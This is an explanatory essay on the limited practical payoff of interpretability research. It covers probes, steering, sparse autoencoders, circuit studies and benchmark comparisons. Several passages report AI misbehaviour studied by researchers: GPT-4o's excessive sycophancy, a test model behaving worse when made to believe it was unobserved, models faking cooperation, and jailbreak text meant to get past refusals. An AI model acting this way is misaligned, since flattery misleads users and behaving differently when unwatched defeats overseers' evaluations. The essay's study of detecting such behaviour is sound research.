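# Why interpretability research has produced few practical applications

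## What interpretability research is, and the complaint that little of it is used

Interpretability research tries to explain how an AI model produces its outputs. Ordinary software rarely needs such a field, because a programmer wrote each instruction and can look it up. A neural network, the kind of system behind chatbots and image generators, learns its abilities during training, when an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers (billions of them, in a large model) until the outputs improve. Developers design the training, but they don't need to understand the mechanisms it produces and almost never do, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere.

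Interpretability research is older than chatbots, and its aims have shifted. Much early work used models simple enough to read directly, such as decision trees. As networks grew, researchers built attribution methods to explain particular decisions by scoring how much each pixel or word contributed to the output. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study how a model solves a whole class of problems. They try to reverse-engineer the network by breaking it into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing it. Sharkey and colleagues think this is necessary because networks often do not solve problems the way people would. For example, image models have identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) used a Fourier transform, which rewrites numbers as waves, and researchers understood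 this only in retrospect.

### Activations, features and the tools for reading them

A language model turns each word into a list of numbers and transforms that list, step by step, into an output. The intermediate numbers are called activations. A real model's list has thousands of entries, but suppose it has only two, and that for a certain request they are x = (3, 4).

The obvious approach is to work out what each entry, or neuron, stands for. This had some success in vision models, where researchers found a "car detector" neuron whose activation depends on whether wheel detectors are firing below the car. It worked less well in language models. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recalled that the company's researchers found a few readable neurons, but that the vast majority mixed many unrelated words and concepts.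 The researchers called this superposition. A model can express more concepts than it has neurons if it represents each concept with a combination of neurons instead of a single one. A feature is such a combination, a pattern in the activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. In the toy model, suppose the feature for "harmful intent" is the direction (0.6, 0.8). The feature is present when both numbers rise together in that proportion, so neither number is enough to identify it alone.

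A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for one such property. Researchers collect activations from examples that they have labelled as harmful or harmless, and fit weights w and an offset b so that

probability = sigmoid(w·x + b)

comes out high for the harmful ones. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), squeezes any number z into the range from 0 to 1. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −4, the toy request gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 − 4 = 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73. The probe puts the chance of harmful intent at 73%. That figure shows that the information is present in the activations. It does not show that the model uses it, since probes, as Sharkey and colleagues stress, detect correlations and not causes.

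Steering intervenes. Researchers add a multiple of a chosen direction v, the steering vector, to the activations while the model is running:

new activations = x + a·v

If v = (0.6, 0.8) and the strength a = −2, the activations become (1.8, 2.4), and the same probe now returns sigmoid(−1), or about 0.27. The model continues computing from the altered activations, and its behaviour changes if it uses that direction. The best-known demonstration is Golden Gate Claude, a version of an Anthropic model that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations after researchers amplified the feature for the bridge.

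For a probe, someone has to decide in advance which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to find the concepts by itself. It is a second, smaller-purpose network with two halves. An encoder turns the activations into a long list of feature strengths f, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

f = ReLU(E·x + c), and rebuilt x = D·f + d

Here E and D are tables of learned weights, c and d are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training minimises

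(squared distance between x and rebuilt x) + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how heavily it counts.

Suppose the toy SAE has three features, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and no offsets. It could rebuild (3, 4) perfectly with strengths of either (3, 4, 0) or (0, 0, 5). With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the second. (An encoder with rows (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) would produce it, because the raw results are −1, −2 and 5, and ReLU sets the negatives to zero.) Training doesn't name the features. A person, or more often now another AI model, has to look at the inputs that activate the third feature and propose a name, such as "harmful intent".

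Using this method, Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model from 2024. Amodei thinks that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. Researchers then try to connect features into circuits, sets of parts that together carry out a task. In one example, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas activates a "Dallas" feature, which triggers "Texas", which together with "capital" triggers "Austin". The outputs of these tools still take work to read, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as complex even after several years of work on the tools.

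### What the field hoped to deliver

Mechanistic interpretability has always had practical ambitions. Sharkey and colleagues want to monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, edit their behaviour, predict what they will do in new situations, improve their training, and extract knowledge from them that people lack. But they concede that the field has "considerable distance to cover" before it makes satisfactory progress on most of these goals.

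The most quoted version of this hope is Amodei's "MRI for AI", a checkup that would have a high probability of revealing a model's tendency to lie or seek power, its vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), and much else. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problem, and scan it again. Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within 5 to 10 years, and set Anthropic the nearer goal of interpretability that can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the same essay, Amodei acknowledges a gap between abstract theory and practical value. The essay's main evidence of progress in closing it is an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others looked for it. Multiple teams found the flaw, some with the help of interpretability tools. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO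 Speaker Series*, Amodei said that the work had no commercial value for roughly the first four years that Anthropic pursued it.

Amodei was still hopeful about interpretability in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he counted it among four defences against AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, and reported that Anthropic had begun using it to improve safeguards and to audit new models before release. These uses go further than the planted-flaw exercise. But he still claimed only "in principle" that interpretability has the special benefit of letting researchers deduce what a model would do in situations that nobody can test.

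In 2025 Amodei feared that AI would advance faster than interpretability, and he now proposes slowing progress in AI capabilities as well as speeding up interpretability. In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for the slowdown on the grounds that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Ball (2026), in the critical commentary *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, wrote that interpretability is one of four areas that would gain from the delay. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it".

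### A workshop on the shortage of applications

By 2025, the gap between the hoped-for and actual uses of interpretability had become a research topic. Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction that year, and in July the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hosted a Workshop on Actionable Interpretability (2025). Roughly, a finding is "actionable" if it leads someone to do something differently outside interpretability research.

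The organisers invited papers on six topics: practical applications to known faults of AI, such as bias and hallucination (fluent but false output); applications in less explored fields, such as healthcare, finance and cybersecurity; comparisons with other techniques, including prompting and fine-tuning; model designs or training methods that draw on interpretability findings; the move from single decisions to longer reasoning and multi-turn conversations; and realistic tests of real-world impact, particularly in large models and in production.

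Under the sixth topic, the organisers invited criticism of the workshop's own premise, including discussion of the feasibility, limitations and future of actionable interpretability. They added that they would welcome "perspectives that question whether actionability should be a goal". Doubting that practical use is achievable is different from doubting that it should be the aim, and a researcher can hold either doubt without the other.

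The Workshop on Actionable Interpretability invited people to doubt its goal, but judging by their titles, none of the posters it accepted argues against actionability as an aim, perhaps because people who reject that aim have little reason to submit to a workshop named after it. Several posters examine limitations, including *Steering off Course*. Eight titles mention sparse autoencoders in some form, mostly as tools for tasks such as making a model forget something or changing when it refuses a request.

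### How much influence the research has had

Much of the case for the complaint that little interpretability research is used rests on a study that reached a fairly positive conclusion. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) collected all papers from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. They added the papers that these cite and the papers that cite them, building a citation graph of 185,384 papers, and trained a classifier to sort them into subfields. They also surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability, and labelled several hundred influential papers by theme.

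Interpretability did well on the usual academic measures. Most citations of its papers came from outside the subfield, and 133 of the 138 survey respondents considered the work important. Of the respondents who did not work on interpretability, 60% said it gave them research ideas.

There is weaker evidence that people have used interpretability research to build things. Other researchers cite the most influential interpretability papers chiefly as background, less often for their methods, and least often to compare results. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside the subfield, 28 were not highly influenced by any interpretability paper, according to citation labels from the search engine Semantic Scholar. Most survey respondents thought that five years of progress in NLP would have been slower without interpretability, but not impossible. 31% thought interpretability was unimportant for engineering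 large language models, the worst result of the five areas surveyed. People who worked on interpretability rated its contribution to progress lower than outsiders did.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a position paper by Orgad, Barez and colleagues that grew partly out of the workshop, cites the study as showing that the field's influence is "predominantly conceptual", and that most citations do not credit interpretability work with changing training, architecture or evaluation. This summary is much harsher than the original study, although Marius Mosbach and Mor Geva co-wrote both papers. Mosbach and colleagues also looked at papers from outside the subfield that drew heavily on one of its ten most-cited works, and found that over 33% of them proposed new methods. They offer these as counterexamples to the claim that interpretability does not influence modelling.

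Both readings depend on what the study counted. It covers "interpretability and analysis", which includes any work that aims at a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or work internally. One of its examples of influence is a group of methods for reducing bias that cite datasets for measuring stereotypes. These datasets test a model's outputs, so using them doesn't require examining the network's internals. The initial set of papers also leaves out the big machine-learning conferences and the blog posts where much mechanistic work appears. The study is therefore good evidence that NLP researchers read and value analysis of their models, but poor evidence, in either direction, about sparse autoencoders or circuits. It also provides little evidence about industry, because only one respondent was a practitioner who did not do research.

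The other figure in circulation comes from the workshop, where Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who explicitly flagged the work as insufficiently actionable. This measures reviewers' opinions of manuscripts, not whether anyone later used the results, so the other 78.2% were not necessarily useful. Because one complaint was enough to count a paper, the share is also larger than the rate of complaint per review. If every paper had three reviewers who judged independently, complaints in about 8% of reviews would produce this share. On the other hand, the share might well be higher for the field at large, since these authors had chosen a workshop on actionability, and some reviewers may not have mentioned their doubts. The figure is fair evidence that some researchers struggle to say what their findings are for, even when asked.

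### The improvements that Potts credits to interpretability

Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor who works on interpretability, thinks the complaint is unfair. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he lists improvements to AI models that came from studying them, and says the list could be very long. Some of his examples are stronger than others.

The best example is probably the induction head, a component of a language model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it. A model that has read "Mr Dursley" once can then complete "Mr" with "Dursley" the next time. Researchers discovered induction heads by studying the inner workings of small models. According to Potts, the discovery led to better state-space models, including H3 and BASED. State-space models keep a running summary of fixed size as they read, whereas the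 standard design, the transformer, can look back at every earlier word. They therefore need less computation on long texts but tend to find exact copying hard, so it helps a designer to know that copying matters and how transformers do it. This example counts even under a strict definition of the field, because researchers found a mechanism inside a network and other people used that knowledge to build something.

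An older example also holds up. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to trace what an image network was responding to, and used it to find a classifier that achieved the best results yet on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test. They looked inside the network but did not reconstruct a circuit. Potts also credits causal abstraction, a theory for matching parts of a network to steps in a human-readable algorithm, with better steering of language models. Steering is itself an interpretability tool, so the practical value of this improvement depends on whether steering is worth using.

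The remaining examples depend more on how interpretability is defined. Vision transformers improved after the discovery of register tokens, spare slots in the input where the network can store intermediate results. Studies of attention sinks, positions that receive more attention than their content warrants, led to other fixes. Researchers who saw the limits of early positional encodings, which represent each word's position in the input, found replacements that helped make very long inputs possible. Potts grants that the analyses behind such advances may be "free-form" and "ad hoc", mixing intuition with trial and error, but maintains that this "is still interpretability work".

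A sceptic could reply that this definition makes it almost impossible for interpretability to fail. Engineers nearly always look at how a network behaves before they improve it, and if that counts as interpretability, the field gets some credit for every advance in AI. Potts argues that critics who place the improvement step outside interpretability define the field too narrowly. This is partly right, since a definition that excludes each finding as soon as it proves useful would guarantee the complaint. But people usually make the complaint about the specialised tools, such as probes, SAEs and circuits, and for those the list shrinks to induction heads and perhaps one or two others.

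### Potts's concession on safety

Potts largely agrees with the critics about safety. In Potts's view, the gains so far seem to come mostly from testing behaviour, adjusting training by rules of thumb, and sound software design. Potts's example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic in spring 2025, flattering users and agreeing with them to excess. People noticed this from its behaviour. OpenAI traced the causes by free-form analysis and fixed the problem by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. As far as is publicly known, nobody found a circuit for sycophancy or traced it to particular activations, and no internal monitor gave a warning. Potts writes that if advanced interpretability had played a meaningful part, it would have been convincing evidence that the field can serve safety.

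This is hard to reconcile with the list of improvements. If ad hoc analysis counts as interpretability when it yields better positional encodings, then the free-form analysis that explained GPT-4o's flattery counts too, and Potts has the missing success story. If it doesn't count, several items on the list have to be removed. The narrow definition seems better for both purposes, because everyone agrees that studying how a model behaves is useful, and the dispute is over whether the specialised tools add anything to that.

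Interpretability research has somewhat more safety uses to show now than when Potts was writing. Amodei describes an experiment in which Anthropic's interpretability team altered a test model's internal state to make it believe nobody was evaluating it, and it then behaved worse. Behavioural testing alone would have struggled to show this, since a model that detects a test can behave well throughout. If Potts's livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would still rely in the near term on large teams of people and AIs attacking the model from outside. Potts would fund interpretability as a long-term investment for when such tests begin to fail.

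## Can a large model be explained in terms people can follow?

Potts's long-term investment only makes sense if interpretability can eventually succeed. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott argue that the mechanistic branch probably can't.

Some researchers view large networks as complex systems, with huge numbers of parts joined by many weak, nonlinear connections. Such systems have properties that none of their parts has, and scientists rarely explain them from the smallest parts upwards. Meteorologists, for example, forecast rain without tracking individual molecules. Even people cannot fully account for their own decisions, such as why they chose one parking space over another.

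An explanation also has to be short enough to grasp, ideally using only short-term memory. But the weights of a leading model (the numbers that training adjusts) take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could compress them into a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If someone could, engineers could presumably replace the model with something far smaller. A short explanation also leaves out the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle these cases, and they are often the risky ones.

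### What the size comparison rules out

A terabyte is a billion kilobytes, so a one-kilobyte explanation of a one-terabyte model would be a billion times smaller than the model. For a model of several terabytes, the factor would be several billion.

The kilobyte limit is too strict, though. Engineers can repair an operating system without memorizing its source code, because they look up the part they need. An explanation of a model could also be much longer than a paragraph, but one that covered everything would be unmanageable. If each of the billion concepts that Amodei thinks a small model may hold were described in a 100-byte sentence, the explanation would fill 100 gigabytes, and a person reading 250 words a minute nonstop would need over a century to finish it.

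The ratio therefore counts against explaining everything a model does, but not against explaining one behaviour, which may depend on a tiny share of the weights. How much researchers need to explain depends on what they want to claim. They can show that a model contains a mechanism for deceiving its users by finding one, but to show that it has no hidden goal they have to rule out every place where one could be, which requires explaining the whole model. A clean result from Amodei's "MRI for AI" would be a claim of the second kind, although his nearer goal of detecting *most* problems is less demanding.

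### Explanations that failed when researchers tested them

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record. They describe sparse autoencoders, which Google DeepMind made a lower priority in March 2025 after disappointing results, and four other methods or studies that did not live up to early hopes.

Feature visualisation, introduced in 2015, produces pictures of the features that activate a chosen neuron in an image classifier. Some neurons seemed to detect a single thing, such as whiskers. But neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and the pictures tend to be too strange to interpret unless someone has hand-picked them.

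Saliency maps highlight parts of the input according to scores from an attribution method. To test them, researchers set layers of a trained network to random values, which destroys whatever those layers have learned. The maps from guided backpropagation, one of several saliency methods, barely changed, so they can't have been showing what the network had learned.

In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron. When they repeated the search in a different dataset, the neuron responded to other kinds of sentences instead. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and found a group of components that seemed to carry out a particular task. When they slightly changed the task's format, those components did worse, so other parts of the model must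 have been involved too.

Induction heads are a counterexample to Hendrycks and Hiscott's conclusion that no finding has lasted. Saliency maps are also a poor example for their argument, because they score parts of the input and don't reverse-engineer anything. The BERT and Chinchilla results are better evidence, because the explanations in both cases worked on the data researchers had studied but failed on other data, as one would expect if short explanations leave out the exceptions.

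### Working from the top down

Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models. They favour representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons instead of individual neurons or circuits. In a simple version, researchers record a model's activations while it follows instructions to be honest, and again while it follows instructions to lie. They then subtract the averages:

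v = average(honest activations) − average(dishonest activations)

Researchers can use v as a steering vector to make the model more honest, or measure how far new activations point along it, much as a linear probe would. Hendrycks reports using representation engineering to make models more honest and more resistant to attacks, and to remove their knowledge of concepts with dangerous uses. The article also reports that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that how the parts are organised matters more than any one part.

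Hendrycks and Hiscott's case is only against mechanistic interpretability, since the representation engineering they propose instead is also a form of interpretability. Their alternative can also miss edge cases. A single direction greatly simplifies whatever a model does when it tells the truth, so the model could deceive someone in a way that the direction doesn't capture.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. Hendrycks thanked the team for its openness but said that anyone could have foreseen the outcome, and that he had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems for this reason. The team itself thought the goal was far out of reach but did not rule it out.

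### Networks as systems that people built

Potts thinks the comparison with natural systems should encourage researchers. Biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and neural networks ought to be much easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed. Researchers can indeed read every number in a network, delete any part of it and run the same input again, which no biologist can do with an animal, but this access doesn't make the explanation any shorter.

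The clearest evidence for this comes from *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. Some of the networks read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest. Under ARC's strict standard for understanding, researchers have to calculate a network's accuracy from its weights, without trying it on examples, and count the surprise involved in bits. A yes-or-no check that was equally likely to go either way adds one bit. They fully understand the network if the total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it.

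The smallest network in this family has 10 weights and takes two numbers as input. ARC's researchers checked the signs of all ten weights and the sizes of four (14 bits), made four comparisons between calculated quantities (4 bits), and confirmed two near-equalities, each accurate to 1 part in 2^11 (22 bits). These total 40 bits, plausibly as many as training used. From these facts they calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

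The largest network that ARC more or less understands has 32 weights. In a network with 432 weights, its researchers worked out roughly what five of the 16 neurons compute, and even built a better network by hand, but most of the other neurons were too densely connected for the same approach. This is a fair amount of understanding by an everyday standard. But language models can easily do the tasks these tiny networks do, so ARC considers fully understanding the networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. ARC mainly wants an algorithm that produces the estimates, rather than explanations that people can read, and it doubts that "interpretability" is the right word for its work.

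### The case for aiming at full understanding

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, accepts that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the possible benefits justify trying. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao compares testing a model's behaviour to debugging a program by making it print a few values as it runs. Each run gives a little information, and the programmer can easily misunderstand what is happening. A debugger shows the program's internal state directly and often reveals several false assumptions at once. Seeing inside a model in this way would help most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, for example when a model may only be pretending to cooperate. But in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues still call it uncertain whether current mechanistic methods are good enough for the failures that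 behavioural testing misses.

Gao also argues that future AI will probably be very different from today's models, so researchers need knowledge that will still apply to it. Developers who know why a safety method works, rather than only that it works, have a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail. Relying on a method without knowing why it works is like fixing software by switching settings on and off at random.

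Gao also thinks researchers can measure progress. They can replace a model's activations with the values an explanation predicts, or disrupt everything outside a proposed circuit, and check whether the model still performs as well. Gao says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Gao takes the zero scores as a sign that there is plenty of room to improve. They also mean that nobody has yet fully explained a language model by the field's standards.

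One commenter under Gao's post thinks the goal is unattainable because AI systems absorb much of the detail of the world, and a person can't hold all of it. A weaker goal would be for a person to be able to answer any one question about the model, given enough time. But to be certain of the answer, that person would still have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it. If Gao settles for strong evidence instead, the commenter sees little difference between that and the less ambitious research Gao argues against. This objection is stronger than the one based on the billion-to-one ratio, because it applies even to a single behaviour. The commenter still wants most of the ambitious research to continue, partly because it seems more likely to carry over to very different AI systems.

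### Circuits in models built to be simple

Gao's main evidence of progress is a comparison with a well-known 2022 study of how a small language model identifies indirect objects, for example by completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit described in that study contained over two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had more than 1,500, and the explanation left out the model's other main type of layer. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

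In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which most weights are zero. They kept only the largest weights after each training step, down to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Then, for each of 20 simple tasks in Python code, they pruned as much of the model as they could while it still performed well. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of comparable ability.

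In one task, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. If the threshold is 0.15, a nested list with two opening brackets among ten symbols scores 2/10 = 0.2, and the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to forty symbols, the score falls to 2/40 = 0.05, and the model closes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model. Similar inputs also caused errors in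 ordinary models of similar ability. So, at least in a small model, a short explanation can reveal an edge case as well as hide one.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of comparable ability, and the researchers have struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable models. Gao also concedes that the comparison with the 2022 study is imperfect, because that study explained an existing model, while the new one trained models from scratch to be easier to explain.

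Gao guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models, and some early evidence supports this. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they edited the sparse model's activations to switch the type of quotation mark and translated the edit, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second test, on colons, had a weaker effect. Ordinary models may also be easier to interpret than researchers assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with one major group of neurons as with SAE features.

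None of these tasks is much like having a goal. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Gao's forum post announcing the sparse-circuits paper (2025), asked how the method could scale to the principles a model uses for important decisions, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons. The paper acknowledges that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

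### Whether the circuits describe the model

A readable circuit can also be wrong. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment on short English sentences and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then tried the pruning method on a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "when" after a girl's name and "is" after a boy's. Pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. Removing the right parts of a network can evidently create a behaviour the network never had.

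Drori also studied sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Every example used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The original model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must have been matching the first name. But pruning often found a circuit that used only the opposite-gender rule. This is the same kind of failure as in the BERT and Chinchilla studies. Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training. Drori's pruning method differed somewhat from the one Gao and colleagues used, which may have made the problem worse.

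Tools for ordinary models can have a similar fault. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an ICML 2026 paper, examines the cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, which researchers use to trace circuits. In a toy model whose mechanism was known, the transcoder could replace a chain of steps with one-step shortcuts that gave the same answers. In the Dallas example, this would mean connecting "Dallas" directly to "Austin" and leaving out the intermediate step, "Texas".

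One remedy is to make the test harder. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of an ordinary language model with 67 million parameters into simple components. For each input, the algorithm identifies the components the model needs, then searches for the combination of supposedly unneeded ones whose removal changes the output most. If even that removal leaves the output largely intact, the explanation is less likely to depend on deletions that happen to cancel out. The researchers understood the components well enough to rewrite by hand part of how the model predicts emotions.

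Researchers can still explain only a small share of a model's individual weights. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) deleted single weights, had an AI model write a short rule for when each one matters, and tested the rules on new text. The rules held up reliably for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights sampled from two sparse models, and for 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. These figures are probably too low, because the rules could refer only to nearby words and symbols. But even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

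Explaining only part of a model takes much less computation. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) looked only for the components that process chosen inputs. They extracted the part of a small language model that handles CSS, the code that styles web pages, with about 7% of the computation that a full decomposition had taken. In a larger model, they removed and rewired memorised passages with almost no side effects. But researchers have to supply examples of the behaviour they want explained, so they can't use this method to explain a hidden goal that the model has never acted on.

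## How interpretability tools compare with simpler methods

A partial explanation of a model can still be useful if it helps people do something they couldn't do before. To test this, researchers have to use an interpretability tool on a task and compare it with a baseline, the simpler method people would otherwise use. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found few such comparisons for SAEs, favourable or unfavourable. Most researchers had instead measured how accurately an SAE rebuilds activations from a small number of features, which doesn't show whether the features are useful.

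### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published one such comparison. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to serve ambitious purposes, such as revealing that a model is faking its good behaviour, they should already make something new possible. The team chose a task that matters outside interpretability: detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike any in the training data.

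SAEs seemed well suited to detecting harmful requests in data unlike the training examples. An ordinary linear probe has a weight for each of the thousands of numbers in the activations, so it can learn accidental patterns along with the property it is meant to detect. For example, if the harmless training examples contain more questions, the probe may partly be detecting question marks, and it will do worse on data where harmful requests are questions too. A probe limited to a few readable SAE features is less able to learn such patterns. If a single feature stood for harmful intent, a probe on that feature alone should work on almost any data.

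The team used Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, and read its activations at layer 20, about halfway through. They had 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 similar ones for validation, and 3,850 "out-of-distribution" examples from other sources. Some harmful requests included adversarial text meant to get past a model's refusals, and some harmless ones contained alarming text but asked only for something like a word count. The out-of-distribution examples used adversarial texts and harmless tasks that were not in the training set.

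The researchers scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random harmful example above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 in training and validation and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution examples. Probes on a single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar examples, with most of the improvement coming from the first five features. But they did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution examples, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

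One possible reason was that the SAEs had been trained on general text rather than conversations. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. Compared with a probe on the original activations, its AUROC was only about 0.001 lower on the training data, but 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar data. The SAE was evidently discarding information that matters most when a request is unlike the training examples.

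The implications for SAEs in general are less clear. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE could not represent it with just a few features. Or these SAEs may have learned the right concepts badly, which better training could fix. Smith and colleagues guess that both are partly true.

The SAEs did help expose a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated the harmful examples from the harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before comparing the methods, which was slightly unfair to the SAEs because the ordinary probe also benefited from the cleaner data.

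### The same question on 113 datasets

One task might have suited SAEs badly. Kantamneni and colleagues tested them on 113 datasets, with tasks as varied as spotting front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They focused on conditions where readable features seemed most likely to help: very little training data, few examples of one class, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

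For scarce data and rare classes, the researchers imagined a practitioner who tries several standard classifiers, keeps whichever does best on validation data, and then uses it on new data. Adding SAE probes to the practitioner's options did not improve the final results on average. With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance would have fallen slightly. Validation data is a poor guide when labels are wrong or the test data differs from the training data, so for those two conditions the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with an ordinary linear probe and found that the SAE probe did worse on average.

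In one failure, a feature that seemed to represent living rooms detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with a score of 0.99 on the same scale. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. The feature had learned something closer to an English expression than to the concept its label described.

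The choice of baseline also strongly affected the results. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that collected feature strengths from a whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues had been using only the last word or symbol, and their SAE probes beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. When they applied the SAE probes to the whole prompt, on 60 of the datasets, the win rate rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the baseline also used the whole prompt, so more than half of the apparent advantage came from limiting the baseline to the last word or symbol.

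They too found SAEs useful for checking data. One feature flagged some sentences as ungrammatical that a well-known grammar dataset had labelled grammatical, and a panel of three AI models judged 25% of a sample of 1,000 labels to be wrong. An ordinary probe led to the same discovery, so Smith and colleagues could perhaps have found their question marks without an SAE. But the feature was much more accurate than the probe on the mislabelled sentences. The SAE's features also came with ready-made descriptions, which saves work.

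The two studies are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. Both also relied mainly on Gemma 2 9B and the SAEs Google DeepMind published for it, though Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main tests on a Llama model.

### Steering a model's answers

Detection is only half of what people want from these tools. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for steering as well, using 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma 2 models. Each method had to make the model bring a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. Another AI model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

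score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points gets an overall score of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any of the three is zero, the overall score is zero, so a model that repeats "baseball" forever gets no credit for mentioning baseball.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
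| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
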